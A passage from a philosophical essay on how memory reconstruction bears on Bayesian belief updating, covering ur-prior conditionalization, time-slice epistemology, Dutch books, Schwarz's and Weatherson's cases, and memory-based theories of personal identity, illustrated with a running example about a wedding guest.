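If a friend has just told her about a guest who stormed out of a different wedding, and this raises the chance of a false memory to 0.4, the same memory justifies a credence of only about 0.27. If she can't tell whether the story has influenced her, and thinks it equally likely either way, she should use the average chance of a false memory, 0.25, which gives a credence of about 0.38.

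The ur-prior rule also lets people recover from mistakes. Suppose Ruth counts the news about Daniel's invitation twice and reaches 0.87. Ordinary conditionalization gives her no way to correct this, because she updates from 0.87 when the next piece of evidence arrives. If she follows the ur-prior rule instead, she returns to all her evidence and counts the news once, which gives 0.63 before she adds anything new.

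One objection is that it is unclear what an ur-prior is. Meacham considers several answers:

- It could be the credences a person started out with. But then the simplest version of the rule places no constraint on someone whose first credences broke the laws of probability, as an infant's presumably do.
- It could represent the person's current standards for judging evidence. If these are just their dispositions to form credences, the simplest version of the rule becomes trivial, because it requires people to adopt the credences they are disposed to adopt.
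- It could be any function that yields the person's actual credences when combined with their evidence at each time. This requires the fewest new assumptions, and it still excludes something. If Ruth has exactly the same evidence on two days and different credences, no such function exists.

*Time-Slice Epistemology for Bayesians* raises another objection, that Hedden's version can leave a person with contradictory evidence. Suppose Ruth remembers that Daniel's exit seemed ordinary to her at the time, but it now seems abrupt. If her evidence has to include both that the exit was ordinary and that it was abrupt, she can't conditionalize on it, because the two can't both be true. She can avoid the contradiction by treating only the appearances as evidence, since the exit can have seemed ordinary then and seem abrupt now. She then needs some idea of how likely each appearance would be if he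 had left abruptly and if he hadn't.

### Changes that nobody notices

Philosophers designed most of these rules for people who lose information and know it. The traveller to Shangri-La knows what the guardians do, and Bradley's self-doubting scientist knows about the impairment. But people usually don't notice when they reconstruct a memory. If Ruth's memory of Daniel's exit has changed since the spring, it may feel to her like the memory she has always had, and she will see no reason to apply a special rule.

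A rule based on people's present beliefs about their past credences has the same weakness. *Time-Slice Epistemology for Bayesians* describes Meacham's version, in which people update each credence they might have had on their present evidence, then average the results, weighting each by how likely they think it is that they had that credence. If Ruth thinks her September credence in a quarrel was equally likely to have been 0.3 or 0.5, the news about the invitation would take her to 0.63 or 0.8, so under the rule she should adopt about 0.72. But if the news has distorted her memory and she is sure that her September credence was 0.63, she would count the news twice and adopt 0.87, even though she followed the rule correctly.

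Reconstruction can also add content, which causes a different problem for each rule. The woman in the September 11 study first placed herself in her office and later on the street. If she was certain each time, her earlier credence in the later account was zero, so Generalized Conditionalization doesn't apply. Ruth had no earlier credence about whether Daniel left abruptly, so Bradley's rule may have no credence to return her to. Spohn's rule can handle the new detail if she had already given it some probability, but it allows her to become as confident of the detail as her altered memory makes her.

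Finally, recall can alter conditional credences while leaving the main credence alone. Suppose that Ruth still has a credence of 0.3 in a quarrel when the news arrives. However, she has been remembering how rarely Daniel turns down a party when he is on good terms with the host, and she now gives this a probability of 0.1 instead of 0.2. The news takes her to:

0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 0.77

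In September her credence would have risen to 0.63. Her new figure is an improvement if she has remembered real occasions she had overlooked, and a mistake if she has remembered a biased selection of them. Either way, anyone who checked only whether her credence was still 0.3 would conclude that nothing had changed.

To follow any of these rules deliberately, Ruth would need to know quite a lot.

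| Rule | What she needs to know |
|---|---|
| Bradley's return to earlier credences | Her credence before she had the information, and that she has lost the information or can't rely on it |
| Titelbaum's Generalized Conditionalization | What she was certain of at the earlier time, and her other credences then |
| Spohn's rule of forgetting | Which propositions the forgetting directly affected, and her old credences given each of them |
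| Ur-prior conditionalization | What she seems to remember now, and how likely she would be to seem to remember it if it were true and if it were false |

People can satisfy a rule without knowing any of this. If Ruth forgets the bus timetable and her opinions about the traffic don't change, she has satisfied Spohn's rule. But when a memory has changed without her noticing, she can't check whether she has satisfied the rule or correct herself if she hasn't.

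The ur-prior rule handles unnoticed changes best because Ruth doesn't have to detect them, only to know how often memories like hers are wrong. But she would normally judge this from occasions when she remembers being right or wrong, and her memory of those occasions may be distorted too. An ur-prior may be fixed by definition, but anyone using one has to work out its probabilities with their current memory and reasoning.

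Ruth can also use research on other people's memories, which doesn't depend on her own. If her memory that Daniel left before the speeches is like those in Diamond's study of real events, she can give it a credence of about 0.94, the accuracy rate in that study, without knowing how the memory has changed since the spring. That rate already accounts for false memories, so she doesn't need to apply the 1/(1 + r) formula. She has no comparable figure for the abruptness of his exit, a detail that occurred to her only after suggestive news.

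## Whether an earlier self's credences bind a later self

Under the ur-prior rule, Ruth never needs her September credences, because she works out each new credence from the evidence she has at the time. Hedden and Sarah Moss, who calls the position "time-slice epistemology", think all rational belief works like this. They deny that there are any basic diachronic norms, so on their view what Ruth should believe in October depends only on her mental state then.

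This contradicts premise 1 of the sceptical argument, that rational updating starts from the credences a person had before the new evidence. If the time-slice view is right, the argument fails. But then nothing directly requires Ruth's October credences to fit her September ones, so anyone who replies this way gives up much of what the sceptic was attacking.

### Why only the present might matter

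Hedden argues from a mild form of internalism, the view that what people should believe depends on their own perspective. If Ruth misperceives something and has no way of knowing it, she may still be rational to believe what she sees. Hedden thinks that a person's perspective consists of their present mental state, so any part of Ruth's past that has had no lasting effect on her mind is outside her perspective, just as an undetected fault in her eyesight is. What she thought in September can still affect what she should believe in October, but only through its effects on her mental state in October.

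Frise, in *Justifying Memory*, adds an argument based on Thomas Kelly's example of two diners who each want to leave a 20 percent tip. One has a bill of $15.50 and correctly works out a tip of $3.10. The other has a bill of $13.50, makes a mistake and also arrives at $3.10. Both then forget the bill, and nothing relevant in their minds now distinguishes them. Kelly thinks only the first diner is justified in believing the answer, because only she reasoned well. Frise replies that nobody thinks she was already justified a minute earlier because she was about to reason well. If future reasoning makes no difference to justification, Frise argues, past reasoning makes none either, unless something explains the asymmetry.

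The past can affect the present and the future can't, but Frise argues that this doesn't explain why justification should depend only on the past and present. If a pen is valuable because Abraham Lincoln signed the Emancipation Proclamation with it, why wasn't it already valuable because he was going to? Frise also imagines a diner who works out the tip correctly but never forms a belief about it. If her reasoning justifies her in believing the answer, it is unclear how long she stays justified after forgetting the reasoning.

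That second case is a problem for anyone who thinks past reasoning directly justifies present beliefs. But the direction of causation seems relevant to someone trying to learn about the world. Ruth's beliefs in October could be a result of what she saw in the spring, but not of what she will see next spring.

### Fickle Frank and the physicists

Defenders of the time-slice view have to explain why it seems irrational to keep changing one's mind. Hedden describes a physicist, Fickle Frank, who favours four different interpretations of quantum mechanics in turn over a single day, without learning anything new. Frank seems irrational, but physicists at a conference who defend at least a dozen interpretations between them don't. The natural conclusion is that people have to agree with their own earlier opinions in a way that they don't have to agree with other people's.

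Hedden attributes the contrast to differences in evidence. The physicists have read different papers and had different training, so they can reasonably disagree. Frank has the same evidence all day, and Hedden holds that any body of evidence supports exactly one state of opinion. At most one of Frank's opinions can therefore be right, and we can see that something is wrong without comparing him with his earlier self.

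This explanation depends on the claim that evidence always settles what to believe. Hedden defends it by arguing that someone who rejects it must regard their own opinions as arbitrary, since they could have started from different priors and been equally rational. He also points out that jurors who seem to disagree reasonably about the same evidence bring different memories and background knowledge to the trial. However, nobody has found formal principles that pick out a single correct prior. Considerations such as simplicity and explanatory power can also favour different hypotheses, with no obvious way to weigh one against the other.

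Hedden suggests that in such cases a person should adopt a range of credences. If Ruth's evidence made anything from 0.3 to 0.5 reasonable, she would adopt that range, and the news about the party would move it to 0.63 to 0.8. If she could instead choose any single credence in the range, the time-slice view would need some other way to stop her from switching from one to another. Hedden mentions a rule against being disposed to abandon one's current credences, but Ruth could satisfy this requirement on her present dispositions and still sometimes change her mind for no reason.

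When a person's evidence only grows, Hedden's rule produces the same changes as conditionalization. *Time-Slice Epistemology for Bayesians* describes this as a general strategy of replacing diachronic norms with rules for single moments that imitate them over time. The imitation fails when memories are reconstructed, because recall can also remove or replace evidence. Hedden accepts that if a demon kept changing someone's experiences and erasing their memory of the changes, their beliefs should change each time too. If Daniel's exit seemed abrupt to Ruth on Monday and ordinary on Tuesday, and she never remembered the switch, her credence in a quarrel should be higher on Monday than on Tuesday. From the outside, she might look much like Fickle Frank. If she noticed the switching, she should treat it as noise.

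### A sure loss

The best-known argument for conditionalization is that people who plan to violate it will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. Hedden gives a version of this argument in order to reject it. Suppose Ruth has a flight tomorrow. Her credence that it will snow tonight is 0.5, and her credence that the airline will cancel the flight, given snow, is 0.75. But if it does snow, her credence in a cancellation will be only 0.65.

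A bookmaker offers her the first two bets below this evening, and the third tomorrow morning if it has snowed. The figures are her gains and losses in dollars.

| | Snow, flight cancelled | Snow, flight not cancelled | No snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | +25 | −75 | 0 |
| Bet 2 | +5 | +5 | −5 |
| Bet 3 | −35 | +65 | not offered |
| Total | −5 | −5 | −5 |

Each bet is fair by her credences when she accepts it. Her credence in snow and a cancellation is 0.375, and in snow without one 0.125, so the first bet has an expected value of 0.375 × 25 − 0.125 × 75 = 0. By morning her credence in a cancellation is 0.65, and 0.65 × 35 equals 0.35 × 65, so the third bet also looks fair. The bookmaker adds a cent to each offer so that she has a reason to accept, but she still loses about $5 whatever happens.

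Memory errors can produce the same kind of loss. In September, Ruth's credence in a quarrel, given that Daniel declines the invitation, is 0.63. She therefore thinks $63 is a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if there was a quarrel, and agrees to sell one at that price, with the sale cancelled if he accepts. He declines, and she counts the news twice, reaching 0.87, so she buys the ticket back for $87. She has lost $24 whether or not there was a quarrel. To plan this, a bookmaker would have to know which way her credence would shift, and research on hindsight bias gives some guidance about that.

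Hedden replies that the argument begs the question, because only someone who already believes that one person's successive selves must agree will see Ruth's loss as a sign of irrationality. He compares her case to the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two prisoners does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off if both betray than if neither does. We don't usually conclude that either prisoner was irrational. Ruth's evening and morning selves are in the same position, since each makes the choice that looks best by her own credences and together they lose money.

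Unlike the prisoners, Ruth's two selves presumably care about each other. Hedden answers that the selves lose money because they disagree about how to pursue their common interest, so caring more about each other wouldn't help. Hedden adds that losing money is a practical failing and doesn't show that a belief is unreasonable.

The reply succeeds as a defence, since the bets can't refute someone who already treats Ruth's selves like separate people. Its drawback is that, on the time-slice view, nothing about the sequence as a whole would be irrational even if Ruth knew about the whole scheme in advance, cared only about money and was free to decline every bet.

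### Throwing evidence away

Jennifer Carr objects that the time-slice view permits people to discard evidence. If only Ruth's present evidence matters, she can discard an unwelcome fact by forgetting it, and afterwards she can't be criticized for doing so. Zimmermann's experiment on forgotten IQ results suggests that people may do something like this.

Hedden considers someone whose racial bias makes them selectively forget the evidence against a belief. They are irrational for having the bias if it persists, but if they have since lost it, Hedden thinks neither they nor the belief need be irrational. If the bias had instead kept them away from the conferences and bookshops where that evidence was available, we wouldn't call their belief irrational for leaving out evidence they never met. Forgetting puts them in a worse position, as does any gap in their knowledge. Hedden does condemn people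 who ignore evidence they still have.

The comparison with bookshops is only partly convincing. Someone who never saw the evidence has a belief based on everything they learned, whereas someone who saw it and forgot it has abandoned a better-informed opinion without learning anything that favoured the change. On the time-slice view, the second person's present belief fits their present evidence, but the view provides no grounds for objecting to the change itself.

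### Norms for a process

Abelard Podgorski defends diachronic norms by pointing out that reasoning is a process. We criticize people for how they move from one thought to the next, as well as for the combinations of beliefs they hold at one moment. The diner who miscalculated her tip made her mistake while working from the bill to the answer.

Schwarz (2025), in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, uses the same idea to answer the argument from internalism. In that argument, Ruth is wondering in October what to believe and has no access to her September credences. If conditionalization required her to look up those credences and revise them, she might be unable to comply. It would also be hard to explain why she should revise her own old credences and not those of two equally well-informed friends. Schwarz thinks this misreads conditionalization, which governs how her September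 state should change when new information arrives. Her own old credences matter because they are what is changing. Similarly, a rule for how a bank balance should change when a payment comes in applies whether or not the account holder remembers yesterday's balance.

Schwarz argues that internalists can accept this because minds exist over time, so a requirement on how a mind changes doesn't depend on anything outside that mind. He also asks us to imagine a creature made by stitching together one-second segments of many rational people in random order. Each segment might be perfectly coherent, but we wouldn't recognize the result as a rational agent, or as an agent at all.

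In a more ordinary example, you see someone put two apples into an empty cardboard box and then take one out. You should believe that one apple is left, and Schwarz thinks we can't explain this without assuming that you should still have the information that two went in. A time-slice theorist would say that what you should believe depends on whether you remember this. Schwarz replies that if you now believe the box holds five apples, or have no idea how many it holds, something has gone wrong.

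This is a claim about ideal thinkers. Schwarz allows that forgetting can be rational for humans, whose capacity is limited. What they should believe may then depend on empirical details of how their memories work.

If conditionalization governs a process, premise 1 is true of ideal belief change, but it no longer leads so easily to premise 2. Ruth's credence of 0.3 has to develop in the right way between September and October, but she doesn't have to retrieve it.

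### When evidence gets worse

Schwarz also argues that a person should sometimes keep a belief that their evidence no longer supports. Suppose a machine scans Ruth sitting in a kitchen and builds a perfect copy of her and the room somewhere else. On Monday, before she starts the machine, Ruth is confident that she once went to school. By Friday, two people seem to remember going to school, but only one of them did.

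Suppose Ruth's evidence includes only what the original and the copy have in common, and doesn't favour being either one. If her beliefs should match her present evidence, she should give a credence of 1/2 to being the original, and become correspondingly unsure whether she ever went to school. Schwarz thinks she should stay confident, because she knew on Monday that there would be a copy by Friday, and this gave her no reason then to doubt that she had been to school. News that she fully expected and considered irrelevant shouldn't change her mind when it arrives.

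Becoming unsure would also have odd consequences. Ruth would give up true beliefs, and she could have foreseen doing so. She might pay 90 cents on Monday for a ticket worth a dollar if she went to school, then sell it back for 60 cents on Saturday. She could even manipulate her own opinions by having herself copied. If she had a lump in her neck that might be cancer, she could order 100 copies of herself with harmless lumps. Once they existed, she would be about 99 percent confident that her own lump was harmless, although making copies does nothing to the original lump.

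Schwarz argues that Ruth could simply keep her confidence, so these consequences are not just bad luck, even though losing information often makes beliefs less accurate.

Schwarz admits that the examples are far-fetched and that matching beliefs to present evidence may work well in ordinary life. For instance, the two approaches can agree about forgotten evidence if the surviving belief itself counts as evidence.

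### Three chests

A time-slice theorist could try to avoid the problem with the copy by counting only genuine memories as evidence. Ruth's memory of school comes from having gone there and the copy's doesn't, so Ruth would have evidence that the copy lacks. Schwarz devised a case to show that this creates a new problem.

A treasure is in one of three chests, one red, one green and one blue, and Ruth gives each a credence of 1/3. On Monday an experimenter opens the red chest in front of her. If the treasure is there, then at midnight he puts her into whatever state she would have been in if she had found the chest empty. On Tuesday he does the same with the green chest. Ruth knows the whole plan. By Wednesday she will seem to remember two empty chests, wherever the treasure is.

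| Treasure is in | What she genuinely remembers on Wednesday | Credence in blue if only genuine memories count |
|---|---|---|
| Red | The green chest was empty | 1/2 |
| Green | The red chest was empty | 1/2 |
| Blue | Both chests were empty | Almost 1 |

Her credence in blue therefore rises from 1/3 to at least 1/2, whatever happens. Its average over the three equally likely locations is about 2/3. But she knew on Sunday that it would rise, so the increase can't reflect anything she discovered. On Sunday, a bookmaker could sell her a ticket that pays $30 if the treasure is not in the blue chest. She would think $20 a fair price, and by Wednesday she would sell it back for $15 or less.

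An ideal thinker would remember where the treasure was. Ruth can't, because the experimenter has made her Wednesday state the same whatever she saw. If she were built to wake up on Tuesday certain that the treasure was in the red chest, regardless of what she had seen, she would be right when it was there, but only by luck. Schwarz recommends that she plan for the erasure by updating as though she were learning nothing, which leaves her with a credence of 1/3 for each chest.

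A time-slice theorist who counts apparent memories as evidence reaches the same answer. Ruth would seem to remember two empty chests no matter where the treasure was, so the memory favours none of the three. The case therefore counts against a particular view of memory evidence, but it need not refute Hedden's rule.

Schwarz briefly considers a milder kind of tampering. Ruth sees the treasure in the red chest, and the experimenter gives her a vivid experience of remembering the chest empty but leaves intact her belief that the treasure was there. She knows she would have this experience no matter what, so she should ignore it and keep the belief. This case is closer to ordinary reconstruction, which can change how a scene looks in memory without changing every opinion the person formed from it.

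### Remembered facts

Weatherson (2015), in *Memory, Belief and Time*, argues that genuine memories are special. When Ruth learns a fact, it stays part of her evidence unless she forgets it or gets a good reason to distrust her memory. That second exception applies in the case of the chests, because Ruth knows about the erasures and so can't rely on either memory. Weatherson's view therefore seems to avoid the automatic rise in her credence.

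Weatherson's main argument is a variation on the Shangri-La story. Attendants offer each traveller Vegemite or Marmite on toast. Sati likes Vegemite, chooses it and goes over the mountains. Joe prefers Marmite, so the priests, who dislike Marmite eaters, toss a coin and send him by sea. They then give him false memories of always having preferred Vegemite and of having crossed the mountains. At the top, Sati hears about this and is relieved that she chose Vegemite. Weatherson thinks she still knows that she did. She has learned that her memories would be unreliable if she had liked Marmite, but that is no reason to distrust the ones she has.

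Joe seems to remember the same things as Sati. If apparent memories are all the evidence either has, they should be equally confident. Suppose one traveller in ten prefers Marmite. Of every 100 travellers, 90 will have chosen Vegemite and about five will have false memories of choosing it, so Sati and Joe should both be about 95 percent confident that they chose Vegemite. On Weatherson's view, Sati can be surer than that, and Joe should not be very confident.

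The example is more persuasive about Sati than about Joe, because nothing in Joe's situation could prompt him to be less confident than she is. Weatherson partly allows for this by distinguishing whether a belief is rational from whether the person who holds it is wise. Joe's belief may lack support even if a wise person in his place would hold it too.

Weatherson also raises a problem for anyone who thinks apparent memories are useless without some reason to trust them. People learn how reliable their memory is by remembering when it was right, so they could never acquire a first reason to trust it. A time-slice theorist can answer that an apparent memory justifies belief until there is reason to doubt it. Weatherson accepts that this avoids the circularity, but finds it strange when applied to mathematics. Someone who uses a remembered theorem in a proof would be reasoning partly from a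 fact about their own mind, when they seem to be reasoning only about numbers.

Memories that a person reconstructs only when prompted fit Weatherson's view less well. In one of his examples, Ankati says she hasn't changed planes at Chicago's O'Hare airport for over five years. A friend mentions her trip to Hong Kong, and she realizes she flew home through O'Hare. If she had believed this all along, she was contradicting herself a moment earlier. Weatherson concedes that the time-slice view is more plausible here than usual.

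Weatherson suggests that a past belief can be present evidence only if the person originally knew it to be true, so details added by recall are an even harder case for his view. Ruth can't have known that Daniel left abruptly if he didn't. Weatherson discusses a similar case, in which a man believes the wrong baseball team won because he read it in a hacked browser, and he has forgotten where he read it. His only remaining evidence seems to be his apparent memory, as a time-slice theorist would also say.

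### When nobody has noticed the change

Suppose that in the spring Daniel's exit seemed ordinary to Ruth, which was part of why she doubted there had been a quarrel. Her evidence then supported a credence of 0.3 in a quarrel. If she had no memory of how he left, it would support 0.4. If she seemed to remember an abrupt exit, it would support 0.5, after allowing for how often such memories are wrong. In October she learns that he has declined the invitation, which multiplies her odds by 4. The table shows the credence she should then have.

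| Her memory by October | Time-slice view | Diachronic norms |
|---|---|---|
| The exit still seems ordinary | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| The exit seems abrupt, and she suspects nothing | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| The exit seems abrupt, but she knows it would seem so whatever had happened, and her old credence is gone | 0.73 | 0.63 for an ideal thinker, 0.73 on Schwarz's advice |

When Ruth knows that her memory carries no information about the exit, the time-slice view and Schwarz's practical advice agree. They differ when she has no idea that anything has changed. On the time-slice view, her credence should then be 0.80, and her misleading evidence is just bad luck. A defender of conditionalization would say that her credence should be 0.63, because the only thing she has learned since September is that Daniel declined.

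If Ruth's credence changed along with her memory, resolving this disagreement can't help her in October. She doesn't know that she used to remember an ordinary exit, so she can't aim for 0.63. But in September, diachronic norms would have given her a reason to protect what she knew, for instance by writing down how Daniel left.

If her old credence has survived, the two views can give her conflicting advice that she is able to follow. She still mildly doubts that there was a quarrel, but when she pictures the wedding, the exit looks abrupt. A defender of diachronic norms would have her update the old credence on the news and give the picture no more weight than she would have given it in September if she had known it would appear only after news like this. On the time-slice view, she should believe whatever her whole present state supports. That state includes the picture, but her lingering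 doubt may also count, as a sign that she once had grounds for it.

Weatherson thinks that people shouldn't reopen a settled question merely because time has passed, which would favour Ruth keeping her earlier credence about the wedding and updating on the news. But he notes some evidence from forecasting research that accuracy is higher among people who adjust their credences more often. Those forecasters were presumably responding to news about the world, whereas Ruth would also be responding to changes in her own memory. She has to judge whether her old doubt or her new picture of the exit is more likely to be wrong, and the picture appeared only after she had heard something that could have produced it.

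## What has to persist for someone to be updating their own beliefs

Under diachronic norms, Ruth should revise the credences that she herself had in September. This assumes that the woman who doubted the quarrel then is the same woman who hears about the party in October. Many philosophers have thought that memory makes someone the same person over time. If they are right, memory reconstruction might threaten Ruth's persistence as the same person, as well as the credences she starts from.

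### Locke, Reid and Butler

John Locke, in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, defines a person as a thinking being that can consider itself as the same thinking thing at different times and places. He thinks a person's identity reaches back as far as their consciousness of past actions and thoughts. Being the same human being, by contrast, requires only the same continuing life. If Socrates awake shared no consciousness with Socrates asleep, Locke thinks, punishing one for the other's thoughts would be as unjust as punishing a man for what his twin did.

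Locke holds that someone is the same self so far as they can repeat the idea of a past action "with the same consciousness it had of it at first". On a standard reading, "consciousness" here means remembering the action from the inside, as in episodic memory. Taken strictly, Locke's wording makes reconstruction a serious problem. If Daniel's exit seemed ordinary to Ruth in the spring and she now remembers it as abrupt, she isn't repeating the same idea.

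Thomas Reid raised a problem about forgetting in 1785. A boy is beaten for robbing an orchard, captures an enemy standard in his first battle as a young officer, and later becomes a general. The officer remembers the beating. The general remembers capturing the standard but has forgotten the beating. By Locke's memory criterion, the general is the same person as the officer, and the officer is the same person as the boy, so the general must be the same person as the boy. But the general doesn't remember the beating, so by the same criterion he is not the same person as the boy.

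Jonathan Bennett, in a note to his modernized text of Reid, thinks this is uncharitable. Locke may have meant that remembering an action is enough to make someone the person who did it, and may have assumed that identity also passes along a chain from general to officer to boy.

Reid also accused Locke of confusing identity with the evidence for it. Remembering the beating gives the officer a reason to believe he was the boy, but it can't make him the boy. Reid also argued that nobody's identity could consist in consciousness, because consciousness changes from moment to moment. If he is right, reconstructed memory can weaken Ruth's evidence that she was at the wedding without affecting whether she was there.

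Joseph Butler objected in 1736 that the memory criterion is circular. *Personal identity and mental time travel* (Schechtman 2024) illustrates the problem with someone who sincerely claims to remember leading the Norman army at Hastings. We don't conclude that this person is William the Conqueror, because we don't think they really remember it. But our reason for calling the memory a delusion seems to be that they aren't William. If real memories have to be of one's own experiences, we need to know who someone is before we can tell what they remember.

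### Quasi-memory and overlapping chains

Sydney Shoemaker answered Butler in 1970 with the idea of quasi-memory, which Derek Parfit developed. Someone has an accurate quasi-memory of an experience if they seem to remember having it, somebody did have it, and that experience caused the apparent memory in the right way. The two need not be the same person. If a surgeon could copy Daniel's memory trace of the wedding into Ruth's brain, she might quasi-remember walking out before the speeches. An ordinary memory is then a quasi-memory of one's own experience, and a theory of identity can use quasi-memory without assuming the identity it is meant to explain.

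Later theories also allow overlapping connections, which deals with Reid's example of the general, and they include connections other than memory, such as beliefs, values and character traits that persist, and intentions that lead to actions. Shoemaker regarded remembering as one important case of retaining acquired mental states. A retained credence is another, so Ruth's lingering doubt about the quarrel connects her to her September self even when she can't recall forming it.

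The philosopher David Lewis, whom Schechtman quotes, wanted successive mental states to be linked by similarity and by lawful causal dependence. Reconstructing memories makes both conditions harder to meet.

### What reconstruction does to the connection

Reconstruction most obviously reduces the similarity between a memory and the original experience. Schechtman gives the example of remembering that a colleague was at a particular faculty meeting because she almost always attends, when she was absent that day.

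Present influences can also make people look more continuous than they are. *Narrative Identity and Diachronic Self-Knowledge* (Harrelson, 2016) discusses the idea that people's self-image filters which events they recall. A woman who now thinks of herself as independent will more easily remember occasions when she gained financial independence. Her memories then seem to show that she was always independent, but she would have recalled similar ones even if she had changed a lot.

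An apparent memory can also be weak evidence that someone experienced the event at all. If family stories and photographs could have given Ruth a memory of a childhood christening almost as easily as being there, her apparent memory is little evidence that she attended.

Even a vivid memory can come from someone else's account. The neurologist Oliver Sacks clearly remembered a bomb falling near his family's house in the Second World War, until his brother Michael told him that they had both been away at the time. Another brother had described the bomb in a letter. Sacks's memory still came from somebody's experience of the bomb, so whether it counts as a quasi-memory depends on what "the right kind of cause" means.

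Martin and Deutscher held that remembering requires a trace left by the original experience that helps produce the later memory. Their account excludes Sacks's memory, because the information reached him through a letter. It allows much reconstruction, as long as a trace of the event contributes. Ruth's memory of the wedding can therefore connect her to the spring even if the abruptness of Daniel's exit comes from her present suspicions.

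The philosopher Kourken Michaelian argues that remembering does not require a memory trace. In his simulation theory, someone remembers an event if their system for constructing scenes is functioning properly and is being used to represent an event from their personal past. None of the information it uses has to come from the event itself. To function properly, the system must usually produce representations accurate enough to guide action.

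This theory counts more reconstructed scenes as memories, but such memories do less to connect a person to the past. If nothing in Ruth's scene of the wedding came from the wedding, the scene doesn't make her present state depend on what she experienced there. The theory also refers to a person's own past, so anyone who used it to define personal identity would face Butler's objection again. Schechtman stops short of concluding that reconstruction refutes continuity theories. Other connections, such as retained beliefs, could still hold even if episodic memory contributed little.

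### Remembering without a sense of ownership

Reid thought that anyone who remembers an event must be convinced that they existed when it happened. *Memory and the Sense of Personal Identity* (Klein and Nichols, 2012) describes a man who seems to be a counterexample. R.B., a 43-year-old engineer, injured his head in 2002 when a car hit him on his bicycle. Afterwards he could recall scenes from his earlier life at will, and other people confirmed that the events had happened, but he didn't feel that the memories were his. Remembering a childhood day on the beach felt like looking at "a photo of someone else's vacation".

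R.B. knew that he had a degree from MIT, and he regarded that fact as his own. But when he pictured himself studying there with friends, it felt as though his parents had described their own college days. He felt full ownership of memories formed after the injury, and he could plan for the future. He wasn't upset about having to relearn to walk, because he didn't feel that he was the one who had once been able to walk. His sense of ownership returned one memory at a time, in no apparent order, and after about eight months he felt that all of the memories were his.

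Klein and Nichols conclude that the content of an episodic memory and the feeling that it is one's own come from separate components. They use this to defend quasi-memory against Schechtman's earlier argument that an apparent memory that doesn't specify whose it is would either be a delusion or covertly assume the identity it was supposed to explain. R.B.'s memories were accurate and apparently had normal causes, yet when he recalled them, he didn't feel that the boy on the beach was him.

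Roache objects in *Memory and Mineness in Personal Identity* that R.B.'s words don't support this. R.B. said that recalling MIT had "the feeling of imagining", which suggests that the scenes didn't feel like memories. Klein and Nichols took his remark that the beach scene was "not my memory" to mean that the memory wasn't his, but he might have meant that it wasn't a memory. People sometimes remember things without realizing that they are remembering. George Harrison reused the tune of "He's So Fine" in "My Sweet Lord", and the judge in the copyright case accepted that he hadn't done so consciously.

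Roache adds that episodic memory couldn't always be like this. It normally lets people know about their past without having to infer it. If remembered scenes never felt different from imagined ones, people would have to use other information to tell them apart, and Roache thinks this ability would no longer count as memory.

Both readings rest on a few remarks by one man, and Roache's better fits the remark about imagining. The choice between them matters less for updating beliefs than for theories of identity. R.B. said that intellectually he never doubted that these events belonged to his life, perhaps because they fitted so well with everything else he knew, so he could have reasoned from them. If Roache is right, R.B. first had to infer that they were memories, as someone might infer that an unlabelled photograph came from their own camera.

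Some healthy people also feel detached from their past. Harrelson distinguishes knowing one's past from identifying with it. A reformed criminal may describe old crimes accurately while feeling that somebody else committed them. Ruth could likewise revise her September credence without identifying with the woman who formed it.

### People who can't recall their past

After a cardiac arrest, a patient called D.B. couldn't recall any event from his life. He was unaware that he had a past and couldn't imagine his future experiences. Yet he knew what sort of person he was. Klein and Nichols report that many people with severe amnesia can still describe their own traits reliably and accurately. They explain this by proposing that semantic memory holds summaries, such as "usually stubborn", which people can consult without recalling any occasion when they were stubborn.

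The philosopher Carl Craver has argued that people with severe amnesia remain selves, and this kind of knowledge supports his view. Klein and Nichols suggest that it may even sustain a feeling of continuity in people who can no longer recall events. They mention a patient from the 1930s who lost track of his thoughts and perceptions roughly once a second but reportedly felt throughout that he was one continuing person.

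Someone can feel continuous with their past self and still be unable to build on earlier updates to their beliefs. H.M. loved to talk about the guns he had owned as a boy, and he seems to have had no doubt that he was that boy. But after surgery for seizures, he couldn't form new episodic memories, and he didn't know where he was living or whether his parents were alive. If someone had told him that his father was dead, he could presumably have changed his mind, but the new belief would not have lasted, so his next revision would have started from the old uncertainty.

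### One traveller, two arrivals

Hedden uses a puzzle about identity to argue against conditionalization. In it, Ruth steps into a teletransporter in New York. The machine scans her body, destroys it, and at the same moment builds two perfect duplicates, Lefty in Los Angeles and Righty in San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether Ruth has become Lefty, Righty, both or neither.

Lefty now hears that Daniel has turned down the groom's invitation. If Lefty is Ruth, conditionalization requires her credence in a quarrel to rise from 0.3 to 0.63. If she isn't, she has only just come into existence and has no earlier credences to revise. Conditionalization then allows her to start from any reasonable prior and update it on all her present evidence, even if the result isn't 0.63.

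Hedden thinks it is absurd that Lefty should have to settle the metaphysics of identity before deciding what to think about Daniel, because only her evidence is relevant. This supports the time-slice view without relying on his argument that a person's perspective consists of their present mental state.

Facts about identity can still matter as evidence. If Ruth hears about a quarrel from what she thinks are two people, then learns that she spoke to the same person twice, the second report should count for less. But it should also count for less if there were two informants and one had heard about the quarrel from the other. Hedden concludes that what matters in such cases is whether the reports have a common source.

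### Continuity by degrees

A defender of conditionalization could replace identity with psychological continuity that has the right kind of cause. Lefty and Righty are both continuous with Ruth in this way, so both would have to start from her 0.3. Meacham suggested something similar, which he called "epistemic continuity", but did not commit to a particular account of it.

Hedden objects that psychological continuity comes in degrees, while conditionalization either applies or doesn't. If an injury left Ruth only weakly connected to her earlier self, her earlier credences should presumably constrain her less, but he doubts that anyone can turn this into a precise formula. It would be arbitrary to set a cut-off above which the old credences bind her completely and below which they don't bind her at all.

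An example shows part of the difficulty. Suppose Ruth is half as connected to her earlier self as people usually are. Her old credence in some claim was 0.1, her other evidence alone would support 0.5, and she receives news that multiplies the claim's odds by 4. Giving 0.1 and 0.5 equal weight seems natural.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Average the two credences, then update | 0.63 |
| Update each credence, then average | 0.55 |
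| Average the logarithms of the odds, before or after updating | 0.57 |

A sensible rule shouldn't depend on the order of the steps, which rules out simple averaging. Averaging the logarithms gives a consistent formula for a case like this one. But someone would still have to explain how to measure half a connection and why it should get half the weight.

Hedden thinks a different objection matters more. What someone should believe depends on matters related to the truth, such as evidence, and he sees no reason why continuity with an earlier thinker should be one of them.

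### Whatever results from updating

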